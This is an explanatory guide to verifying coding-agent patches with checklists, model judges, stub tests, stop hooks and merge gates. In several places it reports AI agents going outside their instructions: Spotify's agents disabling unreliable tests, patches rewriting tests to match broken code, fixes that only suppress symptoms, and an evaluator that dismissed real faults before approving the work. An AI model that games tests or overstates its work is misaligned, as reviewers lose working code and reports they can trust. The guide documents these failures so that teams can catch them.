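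For refactoring tasks, SWE Atlas runs the project's existing tests on the original code and again after applying the patch. The patch passes if no relevant test changes from passing to failing and any new hidden tests also pass. Without the first run, a failure that was already there could be blamed on the patch. The check also requires that the agent hasn't modified any test files. Forbidding test changes would be too strict for a task such as paging, where old tests may rightly expect the complete list, so the judge should examine each changed test instead.

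Existing tests rarely cover behaviour that the task adds, so checking an item by running the code often means writing a new test. Raghavendra and colleagues had an agent write such tests as an alternative to their checklists. After exploring the repository, the agent wrote a script with at least ten test cases, each reporting a pass, a failure or another problem. The script had to report failures on the unfixed code. Writing it cost about $0.50 per task, roughly twice as much as writing a checklist.

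Anthropic gives similar advice for bug fixes. The model writes a test that reproduces the bug, runs it and confirms that it fails for the expected reason. The test is committed before work on the fix begins, and the author agent may not edit it afterwards. The reason for the failure matters because a test with a misspelt import also fails on the old code, but that failure is not evidence of the bug.

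Some items require the judge to operate the whole application. For visual changes, Anthropic suggests giving the model a browser or screenshot tool and a mock-up of the intended design to compare with the result. A screenshot can show that the "next" button has disappeared on the last page. A recording is more useful for an item about a sequence of actions, such as moving forward two pages and back again, because it shows the steps between the first and last screens.

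The same approach works for software without a visible interface, but a run provides direct evidence only about the cases tried. One SWE Atlas task is to find out why SimpleLogin, an email service, sometimes sends replies to the wrong user. GPT-5.4 reproduced the fault by starting a database, creating two contacts with the same reply address, sending four test replies and recording which user each one reached. But it didn't try an address that matched no contact, so it failed an item that required this case. Gemini 3.1 Pro only read the code and didn't reproduce the fault.

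### Checking that a new test can fail

A test for new behaviour should fail on the old code, but this requirement doesn't work for behaviour the patch must preserve. The nightly export was complete before the paging change, so a good test of it passes on the old code, but so does a test that can never fail.

In SWE Atlas's test-writing tasks, an agent adds tests for code that already works. The new tests must first pass on that code. To check that they also detect a missing implementation, the evaluation then replaces the body of the function under test with a stub, a placeholder that might return a fixed value or raise a "Not implemented" error. The tests must now fail or stop with an error. The task's creator writes the stub by hand.

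In one task, the function under test processes incoming mail for paperless-ngx, a document management program, and the stub returns 0. GPT-5.4 wrote a test using messages the program had already seen. The test expected a result of 0, no calls to the mail server's update function and two messages left in the mailbox. A function that does nothing also meets those expectations, so the stub passed. The reference tests used messages that the function should change. In one of them, correct code reduces the mailbox from three messages to one, whereas the stub leaves all three.

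A team can apply the same check to the export by using the old code as the working version and a stub that writes an empty file. The table also shows what each test would do with the original bug, where the export stops after the first page:

| Test of the export | Complete export | Stub | Export without record C |
|---|---|---|---|
| It finishes without an error | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The file is not empty | Pass | Fail | Pass |
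| The file contains A, B and C | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The stub check catches a test that only looks for errors, but a test that looks for a non-empty file passes the check and still misses the lost record. Raghavendra and colleagues describe the check as a "coarse necessary signal" and suggest that future work could use subtler changes. For a must-have item, it is worth creating a version of the code with the specific fault the team fears, such as an export that reads only the first page, and confirming that the test fails on it.

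### What counts as evidence

A colleague should be able to check a verdict without repeating all the work behind it. *Verify*, a short guide to working with coding agents, recommends asking the agent for test output or a screenshot instead of accepting its claim of success. Looking at the evidence is quicker than running the check again, and it works for sessions nobody watched.

| Evidence | What to record | Suitable items |
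|---|---|---|
| Command and output | The exact command, its output and whether it reported an error | Builds, tests and exports |
| Line reference | The file, the line numbers and why those lines settle the item | Items that the judge can settle by reading |
| Screenshot or recording | The starting data, the steps taken and the result on screen | Layout and user actions |

Each record should also identify the revision of the code that was checked, usually by its commit hash, the identifier that version control gives to a saved state. Suppose the judge records a successful export and the author agent then pushes another commit to improve the error message. The recording now shows an earlier version of the program, and the judge has to check again to find out whether the new commit affected the export.

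Some items require something to be absent, which no single line can show. To show that a patch weakens no tests, for example, the judge can list every test file the patch changes and explain each change. If the patch changes no test files, the command that lists the changed files and its output are enough.

In Anthropic's material, the evidence is the literal test output, the build log or the screenshot comparison. These stay in the session transcript and in the pull request's check results, where a reviewer can see them. A model's summary is weaker evidence because it may leave out a warning or a skipped test.

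A judge that can run code may still only read it. Raghavendra and colleagues categorized the items that leading models failed on SWE Atlas's questions about code. Among the Claude models' failures, 46% involved missing runtime evidence, meaning that the models explained the code when the task required them to run it. Newer models may do this less often. A simple safeguard is to reject any verdict on an item that requires running code unless the verdict includes the command and its output.

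### Allowing "cannot tell"

The judges in both checklist papers and in SWE Atlas can only pass or fail an item, so they have to guess when evidence is missing. They may then approve something nobody has checked or fail a patch only because the evidence is incomplete. In the results, these guesses look the same as verdicts based on good evidence.

A judge can easily be given the option to express doubt. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), a study of agents writing engineering simulations, three models independently labelled how each agent had tested its own work. They gave a short, evidence-based reason for every label and could flag uncertainty. An adjudicator then reassessed the evidence and was instructed not to simply follow the majority.

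The judge should have a third verdict, "cannot tell", and should have to name the missing evidence when giving it. For the export, that evidence might be a run with three records and a page size of two, which someone can then supply. If the judge keeps answering "cannot tell" after it has the evidence, the item is probably too vague.

The scoring formula doesn't cover a third verdict, so the team has to decide how to count it. In the example with weights of 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, suppose the judge can't assess the export and the patch meets the other four items. Counting the export as unmet gives 0.7, and counting it as met gives 1.0. Leaving it out of both sums gives 7/7, a perfect score even though nobody has checked the export. Reporting the range from 0.7 to 1.0 and naming the unassessed item is more honest. If that item is a must-have, the patch has not passed until someone confirms that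 it meets the item.

### Combining tests with the checklist

In their best-of-16 experiments, Raghavendra and colleagues also tried selecting patches with generated tests:

| Method | Issues resolved, Qwen3-32B patches | Issues resolved, Qwen3-Coder patches |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Generated tests | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Checklist | 40.6% | 54.2% |

In an appendix, they used a simple aggregation to combine generated tests with a judge that reads the code, and found that this can work better than either method alone. That seems plausible, because the methods tend to fail for different reasons. Generated tests can be brittle, while the judge may miss a fault that appears only when the code runs.

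Approving a patch is different from selecting one, though, because if a team averages test results with a checklist score, a high checklist score can hide a failed test, just as four met items hid the broken export. SWE Atlas avoids this by requiring a refactoring to pass the regression tests and meet every must-have item. On tests alone, each model would have passed about 60–80% of the refactoring tasks, but pass rates on the must-have items were roughly 15 to 40 percentage points lower.

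A refactoring task for k6, a load-testing tool, shows what reading the patch and running tests each contribute. The agent had to replace two methods with one new method, delete the old code, and make repeated calls return a stored result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the new method but left the old ones in place, which a judge can see by reading the patch. The new method also ran the code again on every call. A hidden test caught this by calling the method twice with the same address and checking whether the second call returned the stored result.

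## Acting on the result: blocking, repairing and human review

A correct patch can still fail an item if the item demands too much or the judge misreads the code. Suppose the judge reports that the nightly export in the paging example still leaves out record C. The team can block the merge, return the item to the author agent, revise the checklist or ask a person to decide. The evidence behind the verdict usually shows which option makes sense.

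| Response | When it fits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Block the merge | A must-have failed and the evidence is clear | A false reject holds up a correct patch |
| Return the item to the author agent | The fault is specific and the agent can check its own fix | The agent satisfies the wording and leaves the fault |
| Revise the checklist | A correct patch would fail the item | People weaken the list to get a patch through |
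| Ask a person | Evidence is missing, the requirement is unclear or a mistake would be costly | Reviewers receive more cases than they can read properly |

A team can combine these responses. If the export's output file contains only A and B, the team can block the merge and return the checklist item with the file attached. If the judge failed the patch because the export uses an internal function instead of following the cursors, the export works, so the checklist item needs rewriting. If the judge answered "cannot tell" because it had no working database, a person can run the export.

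The person who approved the checklist should make any revision, record the reason and have the judge rescore the patch against the whole list. Correcting the one bad item is better than generating a new list, because a patch that fails one list may pass the next without having improved. Gerek and colleagues found that scores varied about four times as much between regenerated lists as between repeated judgments against the same list.

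### Spotify's checks before a pull request opens

Spotify uses coding agents to make changes across thousands of software components. Its *Background Coding Agents* describes three ways this can fail. The agent may produce no pull request, which is a minor annoyance. It may produce one that fails CI, which leaves an engineer to decide whether to repair half-finished work. Or it may produce one that passes CI but does the wrong thing. Spotify's engineers consider this failure the most serious because it is hard to spot when there are thousands of changes to review.

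Their system checks each change before it becomes a pull request:

1. The agent receives a prompt and edits the code inside a container, an isolated environment with few permissions. Other software pushes the code and talks to users.
2. The contents of the repository determine which verifiers apply. A file named `pom.xml` in the top folder, for example, activates a verifier for Maven, a build tool used mainly for Java.
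3. The agent can call a general verification tool while it works. The verifiers behind the tool check formatting, build the code and run tests. Many of them return only a very short message on success and the most relevant errors on failure.
4. Before opening a pull request, the system runs all the relevant verifiers, whether or not the agent has called them. With Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Spotify does this through a stop hook, which runs when the agent is about to finish.
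5. Once the other verifiers have completed, a model judge compares the diff with the original prompt.
6. If any verifier fails, the system doesn't open the pull request, and the user sees an error message.

Spotify tells the agent only that it can, and sometimes must, request verification, and deliberately hides how the verifiers work. This saves space in the agent's context window, which doesn't have to hold long test logs or details of each build system.

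The engineers added the judge because some agents went beyond their prompts, for instance by refactoring code or disabling unreliable tests. Over thousands of sessions, the judge vetoed about a quarter, and the agent corrected its course in half of those. That leaves about one session in eight with an unresolved objection. The most common reason for a veto was that the agent had gone outside its instructions. But Spotify had not yet evaluated the judge, so these figures don't show how many vetoes were justified or how many bad patches it passed.

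Spotify's judge checks the agent's changes against the whole prompt rather than a list of items. A checklist could split the same judgment into statements such as "The patch contains no refactoring unrelated to paging". The agent would then know from a failed item which part of its work to remove.

### Agreeing on "done" before the work starts

In March 2026, Anthropic published an engineering post about a harness, the software that gives models their instructions, tools and feedback, for building whole applications. It uses three agents. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a specification, a generator writes the code, and an evaluator checks it. The first version worked in sprints, each covering one feature:

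1. The generator proposes what it will build and how the evaluator can verify it.
2. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two exchange files until they agree on a "sprint contract". In a project to build a game maker, the contract for the level editor alone had 27 criteria.
3. The generator writes the feature, assesses its own work and hands it over.
4. The evaluator operates the running application through Playwright, a tool for controlling a browser. It tests the interface, the server's responses and the state of the database.
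5. It grades the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade falls below its threshold, the sprint fails and the generator receives detailed feedback.

The separate thresholds prevent a good average from hiding a broken export, the problem described earlier. The contract also gives the generator a definite target before it writes any code. But the generator helps write that contract, so it has some influence over the standard it must meet. A team using this arrangement for a merge gate should have a person approve the must-haves.

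When a single agent built the game maker, characters appeared on the screen but didn't respond to the controls. With the extra checking, the harness produced a playable version, although some bugs remained, including a level with a wall too high to jump over.

The evaluator needed considerable adjustment before it worked well. In early runs, it found real problems, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. It also tested superficially. The engineer read its logs to find judgments they disagreed with and revised its instructions over several rounds. A team that adds a judge to its workflow should expect similar work before relying on the judge's approvals.

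### Goals and stop hooks in Claude Code

A team can build a simpler repair loop with Claude Code's `/goal` command, which Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes. The user types a condition that the finished work must satisfy, and the agent starts working. After each turn, a small, fast model (a Haiku model by default on Anthropic's own service) reads the condition and the conversation. It returns one of three verdicts, each with a short reason:

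- "Not yet met" starts another turn, with the reason as guidance.
- "Met" ends the goal and records success.
- "Impossible" ends the goal and records failure.

A checklist item may be over-specified and require something that no reasonable patch can provide. The "impossible" verdict is useful because it keeps the loop from repeatedly sending the agent back to satisfy such an item.

The evaluating model can't run commands or open files, so it depends on what the agent has already shown in the conversation. Anthropic therefore recommends writing a condition with a measurable result, a stated way to prove it and any constraints that matter. For paging, the condition might require a test command to finish without errors, the output to list records A, B and C, and all other test files to remain unchanged. "The export works" would be a poor condition because the agent could simply claim that it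 does.

A stop hook gives the team more control. The `/goal` command is a temporary stop hook for one session, while a hook in the settings file applies to every session within its scope. The hook in the settings file can prompt a model, as `/goal` does, or run a script. A script is better for checking a build or a test because it can read the result directly instead of relying on the agent's account.

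### How repair loops go wrong

There is still little evidence on how much a checklist-driven repair loop helps. In preliminary trials, Gerek and colleagues returned failed items to the agent that had written the patch. The share of tasks resolved rose on some repositories and stayed the same on others. The researchers call the results encouraging but give no figures. Spotify's experience is consistent with these results, since feedback from its judge led to a correction about half the time.

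The loop can run forever. Claude Code stops it if the agent answers the evaluator for several turns in a row without using any tools, but this doesn't catch an agent that keeps editing files and running tests without getting closer to a solution. Users can add a limit such as "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition. According to Anthropic, the evaluator judges this limit from the conversation too, so a team that needs a firm limit should count the rounds in a script.

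Retries also give a wrong patch more chances to pass. Suppose the judge passes a broken export 5% of the time, and its errors are independent. If the agent returns the same fault five times, the chance that the judge accepts it at least once is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. In practice, a judge may give the same verdict each time, so the real figure could be much lower. Still, two or three rounds are a sensible limit, after which a person should review the case.

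Patches can also grow with each round. When Anthropic's generator designed web pages over 5 to 15 rounds of criticism, the designs tended to become more complicated, and the engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last. In one run, the generator produced a polished museum page by the ninth round, then replaced it with a three-dimensional gallery in the tenth. That surprise was welcome in a design experiment, but a reviewer who asked for one missing record would not want a new export system. The repair instructions should limit the agent to the failed item, and the system should keep every version so that a person can return to an earlier one.

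An agent may also satisfy the wording of an item but not its purpose. Anthropic's generator built a music program with a record button that switched on and off but captured no sound from the microphone. An item asking for "a record button" would have passed. The evaluator caught the fault by checking the feature itself, and recording was still missing when it examined the program a second time.

Feedback to the agent has to identify what is wrong, but if it reveals the exact check, the agent can write code that passes only that check. For the export, the team could report that record C is missing when the page size is two, then check the repair with seven records and a page size of three. The judge should recheck every item after each repair, because fixing the export might break the cursor.

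### Products that check a patch against its ticket

Several products automate part of this method by reading a linked ticket and comparing a pull request with it. They differ in which parts of the ticket they read and how they report the result:

| Product | Source of requirements | Results |
|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit | Title and description, plus named custom fields in the ticket system Jira | Addressed, not addressed or unclear |
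| Qodo | Ticket details, including acceptance criteria held in a Jira custom field | Review comments on gaps, sometimes with a request for manual validation |
| Atlassian's Rovo Dev | Summary, description and custom fields of linked Jira items | Met, missing from the code or needs manual checking |

CodeRabbit first works out which tickets the pull request is meant to complete. For Jira and Linear, another ticket system, it looks for a ticket's key in the pull request's title or branch name, or on a line in the description such as "Fixes PROJ-123". It treats any other ticket in the description as background and takes no requirements from it. It then reads the target ticket, compares the requirements with the code changes and explains any that are unmet or unclear. It doesn't read the ticket's comments for this assessment, so if the requester settled the page size in a comment, someone has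 to copy the answer into the ticket's description.

Choosing the wrong ticket produces the wrong checklist, however good the judge is. Atlassian's *Code Reviewer Update* acknowledges that the company's agent sometimes took requirements from unrelated Jira items mentioned in commit messages. The agent now uses only one Jira item per pull request. Atlassian's current instructions, *Check acceptance criteria in a code review*, tell users to put the criteria in the description or in a field labelled "Acceptance Criteria", "AC" or "ACs".

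In Atlassian's example, a ticket required a new menu item that would be selected by default. The developer added the item but didn't make it the default, and Rovo Dev reported the omission. Atlassian also claims that these checks reduce manual review, but that is the vendor's own assessment.

An older version of Qodo labelled each pull request as fully compliant, partially compliant, not compliant or requiring verification by a person. The current version reports gaps in compliance as ordinary review findings. It can also flag changes unrelated to the ticket, but this setting is off by default. Given how often Spotify's agents exceeded their instructions, a team reviewing agent-written patches has good reason to turn it on.

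All three products take their requirements from the ticket, so a team should inspect the repository and add anything the ticket leaves out, such as the export.

### Blocking or advising

The same check can block a merge or only advise the reviewer. CodeRabbit lets administrators set each of its pre-merge checks, including the one for linked tickets, to "off", "warning" or "error". The default is "warning", which reports a failure without blocking. An "error" blocks the merge only if the team has turned on Automatic Approvals.

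Blocking makes sense when there is strong evidence that a must-have item failed, such as an export file with a missing record. A warning is safer for items judged by a model's reading of the code. Raghavendra and colleagues found many low-value items among the failed ones, so developers would soon ignore or override a gate that blocked on every failure.

GitHub's Code Quality feature, which applies general rules to the code, uses severity to decide which findings block a merge. An administrator can, for example, require developers to fix or dismiss every error and warning before merging, while notes remain optional. A checklist can use its weights in the same way, so that a failed item with weight 3 blocks the merge, one with weight 2 produces a warning and one with weight 1 produces a note.

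CodeRabbit advises teams to start new checks as warnings and make them blocking once everyone agrees on what to expect. This is harder with a task-derived checklist because each task produces new items. The team can instead test the checklist writer and judge together by recording every failed must-have as a warning for a few weeks and noting which ones revealed real faults. If most did, the team can let failed must-haves block changes.

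Any gate also needs an override. In CodeRabbit, a person can tick a box to ignore the failed checks on one pull request, and the results then show which checks they ignored. A team can restrict this option to the requested reviewers, so the pull request's author can't use it. The override should include a reason, because several overrides for the same reason may point to a fault in the checklist prompt.

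CodeRabbit doesn't let inconclusive results block a merge, which is reasonable for a check on the title or description. But if the judge can't assess a must-have, it should go to a person, who can answer that one specific question instead of reviewing the whole patch from scratch.

### What checking costs

Writing a checklist costs much more than judging a patch with it. Gerek and colleagues measured a median of $0.25 per list and about half a cent per patch judged. Across 100 tasks, the most expensive list cost $0.61. These figures depend on prompt caching, which lets a model provider charge less for text it has recently processed. At full price, the median list would have cost $1.16.

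Raghavendra and colleagues compared the cost of checklists with that of generated tests and of a third method, in which the agent writes its own fix and a judge scores each patch by its similarity to that fix. The last column here adds the preparation and the cost of checking one patch:

| Method | Preparation per task | Check per patch | Total for 16 patches | Total for one patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
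| Checklist | $0.245 | $0.003 | $0.293 | $0.248 |
| Generated tests | $0.499 | $0.001 | $0.515 | $0.500 |
| Similarity to the agent's own fix | $0.640 | $0.006 | $0.736 | $0.646 |

Checklists cost the least and selected the best patches. The cost of generated tests includes running them in a temporary environment but not building that environment, which the benchmark supplied for every task. A team that has to build one for its own repository would spend more engineering time.

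The number of checklist items barely affects the cost of judging a patch. For patches of similar length, Gerek and colleagues found that lists with at least 12 items cost only a tenth to a fifth of a cent more per judgment than lists with 9 or fewer. Saving money is therefore no reason to drop a must-have. Judging a patch again after a repair costs another half a cent, plus whatever the author agent spends on the repair.

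Running a whole application and repairing it over many rounds is far more expensive. Anthropic's harness for the game maker cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent, although it attempted a much larger product. A later run built the music program in about four hours for $124.

People's time will often cost more than a simple checklist. If a developer's time costs $60 an hour, five minutes spent investigating a false reject costs $5, as much as 1,000 judgments at half a cent each. Spending more on a careful list makes sense if it prevents even a few unnecessary interruptions.

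### Matching the depth of checking to the risk

The right amount of checking depends on how likely the agent is to make a mistake and how much harm the mistake could do. In Anthropic's harness, the evaluator found significant faults throughout the applications built with Claude Opus 4.5. With the stronger Opus 4.6, the evaluator was unnecessary for tasks the generator could handle reliably alone, but it still helped with the hardest parts. Anthropic concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost when a task goes beyond what the current model can do reliably without one.

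The possible harm matters as well, because even a reliable agent may occasionally delete data or expose private records. A team could divide its work along these lines:

| Risk | Example | Checks | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Correcting a help page | Normal CI | The usual reviewer, after a quick look |
| Moderate | Fixing a sorting error that is easy to undo | A generated checklist and a judge that reads the patch | A reviewer, with failed items as warnings |
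| High | Adding paging where another routine needs every record | An approved checklist based on the repository, with tests of the must-haves | Failed must-haves block, and a reviewer examines the affected callers |
| Severe | Changing permissions, payments or stored data that the team can't restore | Everything above, plus a clarified specification and a trial on realistic data | A person who knows the system reads the critical code, even if every item passes |

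These levels are a suggestion, and no experiment has tested where the boundaries should be. Teams can adjust them using their own history. Code with few tests or several recent failures probably needs a higher level, and a change that the team can release gradually and reverse within minutes may need a lower one.

A team should set the level by what a change can affect rather than by the size of the patch. It can judge this from the files and callers found during the repository inspection, and should raise the level if the finished patch touches anything more sensitive. One task in the study by Gerek and colleagues required changing a single line of Django to set the default permissions for uploaded files. The study's formula for the number of checklist items would set a target of eight for that patch and the maximum of 60 for a thousand-line change to documentation.

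A team should also review the levels when it changes the author agent's model. Anthropic first tried to simplify its harness by removing many parts at once, but the results got worse and it couldn't tell which parts had mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better. A team can similarly turn off the judge for one category of low-risk patches and keep inspecting a sample by hand.

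## Errors a checklist catches

An invented task shows how a checklist can catch faults that tests miss. Users of a text editor can open search only from a menu, and the ticket reads: "Add a keyboard shortcut that opens search." A checklist writer with nothing but this ticket might produce three items:

| Item from the ticket alone | Weight |
|---|---|
| Pressing the shortcut opens search | 3 |
| The user can type a search term straight away | 2 |
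| The shortcut doesn't conflict with an existing one | 3 |

The checklist item about conflicts is sensible, but a judge that sees only the ticket and the patch can't check it, because neither lists the shortcuts already in use.

The writer then inspects the repository and learns three things. The file `keymap.json` lists the editor's shortcuts, and if a key combination appears twice, the editor uses the later entry. The editor saves the open file whenever the keyboard focus leaves the text. The menu command for search pauses this automatic saving before it opens the search panel. The second list keeps the items about opening search and typing a term, but replaces the item about conflicts with two grounded ones:

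| Item added after inspecting the repository | Weight |
|---|---|
| Every key combination already in `keymap.json` still runs the same command | 3 |
| Opening search with the shortcut doesn't save the open file, although the editor normally saves when the text loses focus | 3 |

If the judge can only read the patch, the item about key combinations should also list the combinations already in use. Neither item prescribes a solution, so the author agent can choose any free combination and prevent the save in any way that works.

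Suppose the author agent adds Ctrl+Shift+F to the end of `keymap.json` and connects it directly to the search panel. Its new test, which presses the keys in an empty document and confirms that the panel opens, passes along with the existing tests. But Ctrl+Shift+F used to run Format Document, and the tests for that command call it directly instead of pressing its keys. The patch also bypasses the menu command, so opening the panel saves the file. If a user deletes a paragraph and then opens the panel to check whether anything else in the document refers to it, the deletion is saved before they can search.

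| Item | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing the shortcut opens search | Met | The output of the new test |
| The user can type a search term straight away | Met | A recording in which typed text appears in the search box |
| Existing key combinations run the same commands | Unmet | Two entries for Ctrl+Shift+F, and a run in which the keys no longer format the document |
| Opening search doesn't save the file | Unmet | The file on disk before and after a run with unsaved text |

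The author agent repairs both faults and switches to Ctrl+Alt+F, which is free in `keymap.json`. Every item now passes. But some users have a translation plug-in that registers Ctrl+Alt+F when the editor starts. The plug-in's code is in another repository, and its shortcut doesn't exist until the plug-in runs, so neither list reveals the conflict.

*Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which a patch follows the prompt and passes the tests but breaks a rule that isn't written in the repository. Its remedy is to record the rule together with the patch that broke it. The editor's team could likewise keep a file of shortcuts that popular plug-ins use, so that the next checklist writer would find them.

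### Faults that remain after the tests pass

Many patches that pass their tests still have problems. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined patches by agents from mid-2024 to mid/late 2025. It estimated that project maintainers would refuse to merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. Unlike human developers, the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, and newer agents may do better.

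Another way to look for hidden faults is to generate tests on which a patch behaves differently from the developers' own fix. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found such differences in 29.6% of test-passing patches on average. The study calls these patches "suspicious" because a difference doesn't prove an error. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that a task may allow several outputs or leave some inputs unspecified. A difference is stronger evidence of an error if the task allows the input and the requirement determines the correct result, which a good checklist item states in advance.

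Checklist items can expose seven kinds of error. Except for the unwanted save, the examples below are further invented faults in the shortcut task.

| Kind of error | Example | Item that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Partial fix | The shortcut works in the main window but not in a detached one | The shortcut opens search in main and detached windows |
| Suppressed symptom | The patch hides the "File saved" message, but the save still happens | The file on disk stays the same when search opens |
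| Missed edge case | Pressing the keys twice opens two panels | Pressing the keys while search is open leaves one panel |
| Broken caller | The search function now needs an extra input, which the menu doesn't supply | The menu command still opens search |
| Side effect | Opening search saves the file | Opening search doesn't save the file |
| Unrequested change | The patch also renames several commands | Every changed line serves the new shortcut |
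| Weakened test | The patch deletes a test for duplicate shortcuts | Existing shortcut tests remain at least as strict |

### Problems outside the changed lines

A diff shows only what the author agent changed, so a reader can easily miss a change the agent should have made but didn't. The simplest case is a partial fix. *OmniCode* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, gives the example of a patch that updates the handling of JSON but not XML. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, has a model look for patches like this, which change only one of several similar code paths. Someone reading the JSON change may find nothing wrong with it. If a checklist item names both formats, the judge must also look for the XML change and has a reason to fail the patch if it is missing.

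Edge cases are easy to overlook because code often looks complete once it handles the usual input. A Cursor user's forum post, *Coding behavioral anti-patterns observed from composer2.5 implementation work*, describes agents that build the successful path first and postpone everything else. The user suggests asking what must fail, what must remain unchanged and what happens if the operation stops halfway. Each answer can become a checklist item. One of the Matplotlib checklists that Raghavendra and colleagues print has an item for plots that disappear between saving a figure and loading it again. A judge asked only whether the code saves figures correctly might never check for this.

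Callers can break even when the changed function is correct by itself. Gerek and colleagues give the example of a diff that changes a function's inputs but keeps calls written for the old ones. A careful reader can notice this if the diff shows both the function and the calls. If the calls are in files the patch doesn't touch, a judge without repository access needs a checklist item that names them. A type checker may catch a missing input, but not a change in what an input means, like the one that broke the nightly export.

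### Fixes that create or hide another problem

A patch can remove an error message without fixing its cause. The Cursor user calls this "symptom-only correction". The agent changes the reported example until the existing check passes, but closely related cases stay broken. The user suggests testing for this by varying the example without changing the rule it illustrates. This is one user's account and includes no counts, but *CodeMechanic* (2026) reports a related problem. Its repair system produced 51 patches that passed a replay of the input that triggered the original fault. A manual audit found that 17 of them broke functions the program was supposed to perform. The audit had a separate category for patches that prevent the fault but may silently mishandle malformed input.

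Such patches can look like careful programming. The author agent adds a check or an error handler, and the reported failure goes away. A judge reading the patch without a checklist can easily stop there, especially if the ticket only describes a crash. A checklist item about the correct result requires the judge to find out what the program now does instead of crashing.

Side effects are also hard to notice, because a reader usually follows the code towards the requested result, and the damage may be somewhere else. Another example from Raghavendra and colleagues, django-13417, concerns a property that indicates whether query results have a sort order. For some grouped queries, the property wrongly returned "true". The candidate patch cleared the query's sort order whenever the program added a calculated value. This makes the property return "false", but it can also discard a sort order that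 the programmer explicitly requested. One checklist item required the property to stay "true" for grouped queries with explicit sorting, so the judge had to consider a related case that someone concentrating on the reported bug might not try.

### Changes that a reader may excuse

Unrequested changes are visible in the diff, but a reader may ignore them once the main fix works. *ExecCritic* (2026) follows an agent repairing a bug in Sphinx, the documentation tool. The agent first edited an unrelated parser (code that interprets text). After a generated test failed, it found the right file and fixed the bug there. The final patch passed the official tests but contained the unrelated edit. If a checklist item requires every change to serve the task, the judge has to account for that edit separately, even if it appears harmless.

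Weakened tests are particularly easy to excuse because they pass, which is what a reviewer hopes to see. *OmniCode* lists patches that alter tests to match a broken implementation. A reviewer may assume that the new expected result is a necessary part of the change, but an explicit checklist item requires the judge to compare the old and new tests and explain the difference.

The author agent can make this comparison easier by listing the tests it added. In SWE Atlas, Raghavendra and colleagues require such a list for test-writing tasks, and a judge checks that it describes the tests accurately. The evaluation then runs the tests against deliberately broken code. A team can run changed tests the same way. If a test used to catch a fault and no longer does, the change has weakened it.

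Items about test weakening and unrelated edits say little about whether the patch does its job. Gerek and colleagues scored patches on each of the checklist's four axes separately and measured how well each score distinguished patches that passed the tests from those that failed:

| Axis | AUROC |
|---|---|
| File change | 0.773 |
| Spec alignment | 0.766 |
| Runtime | 0.760 |
| Integrity | 0.583 |

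The integrity axis, which contains the items that prohibit weakening tests, did only slightly better than guessing. This is unsurprising, since a patch can leave every test alone and still fail to fix the bug. These items are still worth keeping for the occasional patch that tampers with tests.

### Comparing a checklist with a general reading

Raghavendra and colleagues also tested a judge without a checklist. It read the task and the patch and assessed whether the patch resolved the request, with general instructions to consider the main task, edge cases and any errors. The table compares its choices from 16 patches with those based on checklists. The scores in the middle row are the full method's scores minus the reported losses.

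| Basis for choosing a patch | Issues resolved, Qwen3-32B patches | Issues resolved, Qwen3-Coder patches |
|---|---|---|
| General reading | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Checklist from the description alone | 36.6% | 52.8% |
| Checklist written after inspecting the repository | 40.6% | 54.2% |

On the Qwen3-32B patches, splitting the task into items helped only when the checklist writer could see the repository. On the Qwen3-Coder patches, a checklist written from the task description alone did somewhat better than a general reading. Some of these differences are small enough to be chance, but together they suggest that a checklist's advantage depends partly on facts the general reader doesn't have, such as the existing shortcuts in the editor example.

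The experiment measured which patches the judge selected, so it doesn't show which kinds of error account for the difference. Published cases better show how particular checklist items expose a fault.

### Matplotlib: no crash, but no layout

The earlier examples of the four axes came from the checklist for matplotlib-26291, where saving a figure with an inset plot caused a crash if the option `bbox_inches="tight"` was set. This option trims the empty space around the figure.

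Matplotlib places the inset by calling an object known as a locator. During a tight save, it calls the locator without a renderer, the component that draws the figure and measures its parts. The locator then tries to get a renderer from the figure it belongs to, but it has no reference to that figure, so it fails with an error.

Qwen3-32B wrote a patch that handled the missing renderer by returning a box at position zero, with zero width and height. It returned the same box if measuring the inset raised either of two types of error. The patch stopped the crash and passed all the benchmark's tests. But Matplotlib uses the box to arrange the figure. According to Raghavendra and colleagues, a box of zero size makes the tight layout ignore the inset, so the saved figure no longer shows it in the right place.

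They connect this fault to four items on the checklist:

| Item, paraphrased | How it bears on the patch |
|---|---|
| The inset keeps its correct position and size | A zero-size box loses both |
| Absolute and relative sizes both still work | The box ignores whichever size the user chose |
| The fix works when saving with the tight option | The save finishes, but the layout is wrong |
| Existing code that uses insets continues to work | A program that used to place an inset may now lose it |

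The item about position and size is the most useful because it describes what the user should see. A judge could take "The fix works" to mean only that the program doesn't crash, and the item about existing code is too broad, as explained earlier. The change would have passed an item requiring the error to disappear.

A general reading of the candidate code could miss the fault. According to its comments, the dummy box avoids errors during tight layout. This is true, but a reader who accepts that explanation may not consider how a zero-size box affects the picture. A judge that can run the code could check by saving the same figure with and without the tight option, then comparing the inset's size and its position relative to the main plot.

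### Django: default sorting fixed, explicit sorting broken

Gerek and colleagues examine a patch for django-14122, a bug in the way Django builds database queries. A programmer can give a type of record a default sort order, which Django calls `Meta.ordering`. Django was also using the default sort fields to group records, which could separate records that belonged in the same group. Suppose a program counts articles by author, and articles sort by date by default. If the date becomes part of the grouping, two articles that one author wrote on different days produce two counts of one instead of one count of two.

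The developers' fix adds a condition that stops Django from adding sort fields to the grouping when they come from the default order. The candidate patch, from a coding system named Gru, removes the entire step that adds sort fields. As a result, Django also leaves out a sort field that the programmer requests with `order_by()`, unless the query already includes it for another reason. The query can then fail, because some databases reject queries that sort groups by a field outside the grouping.

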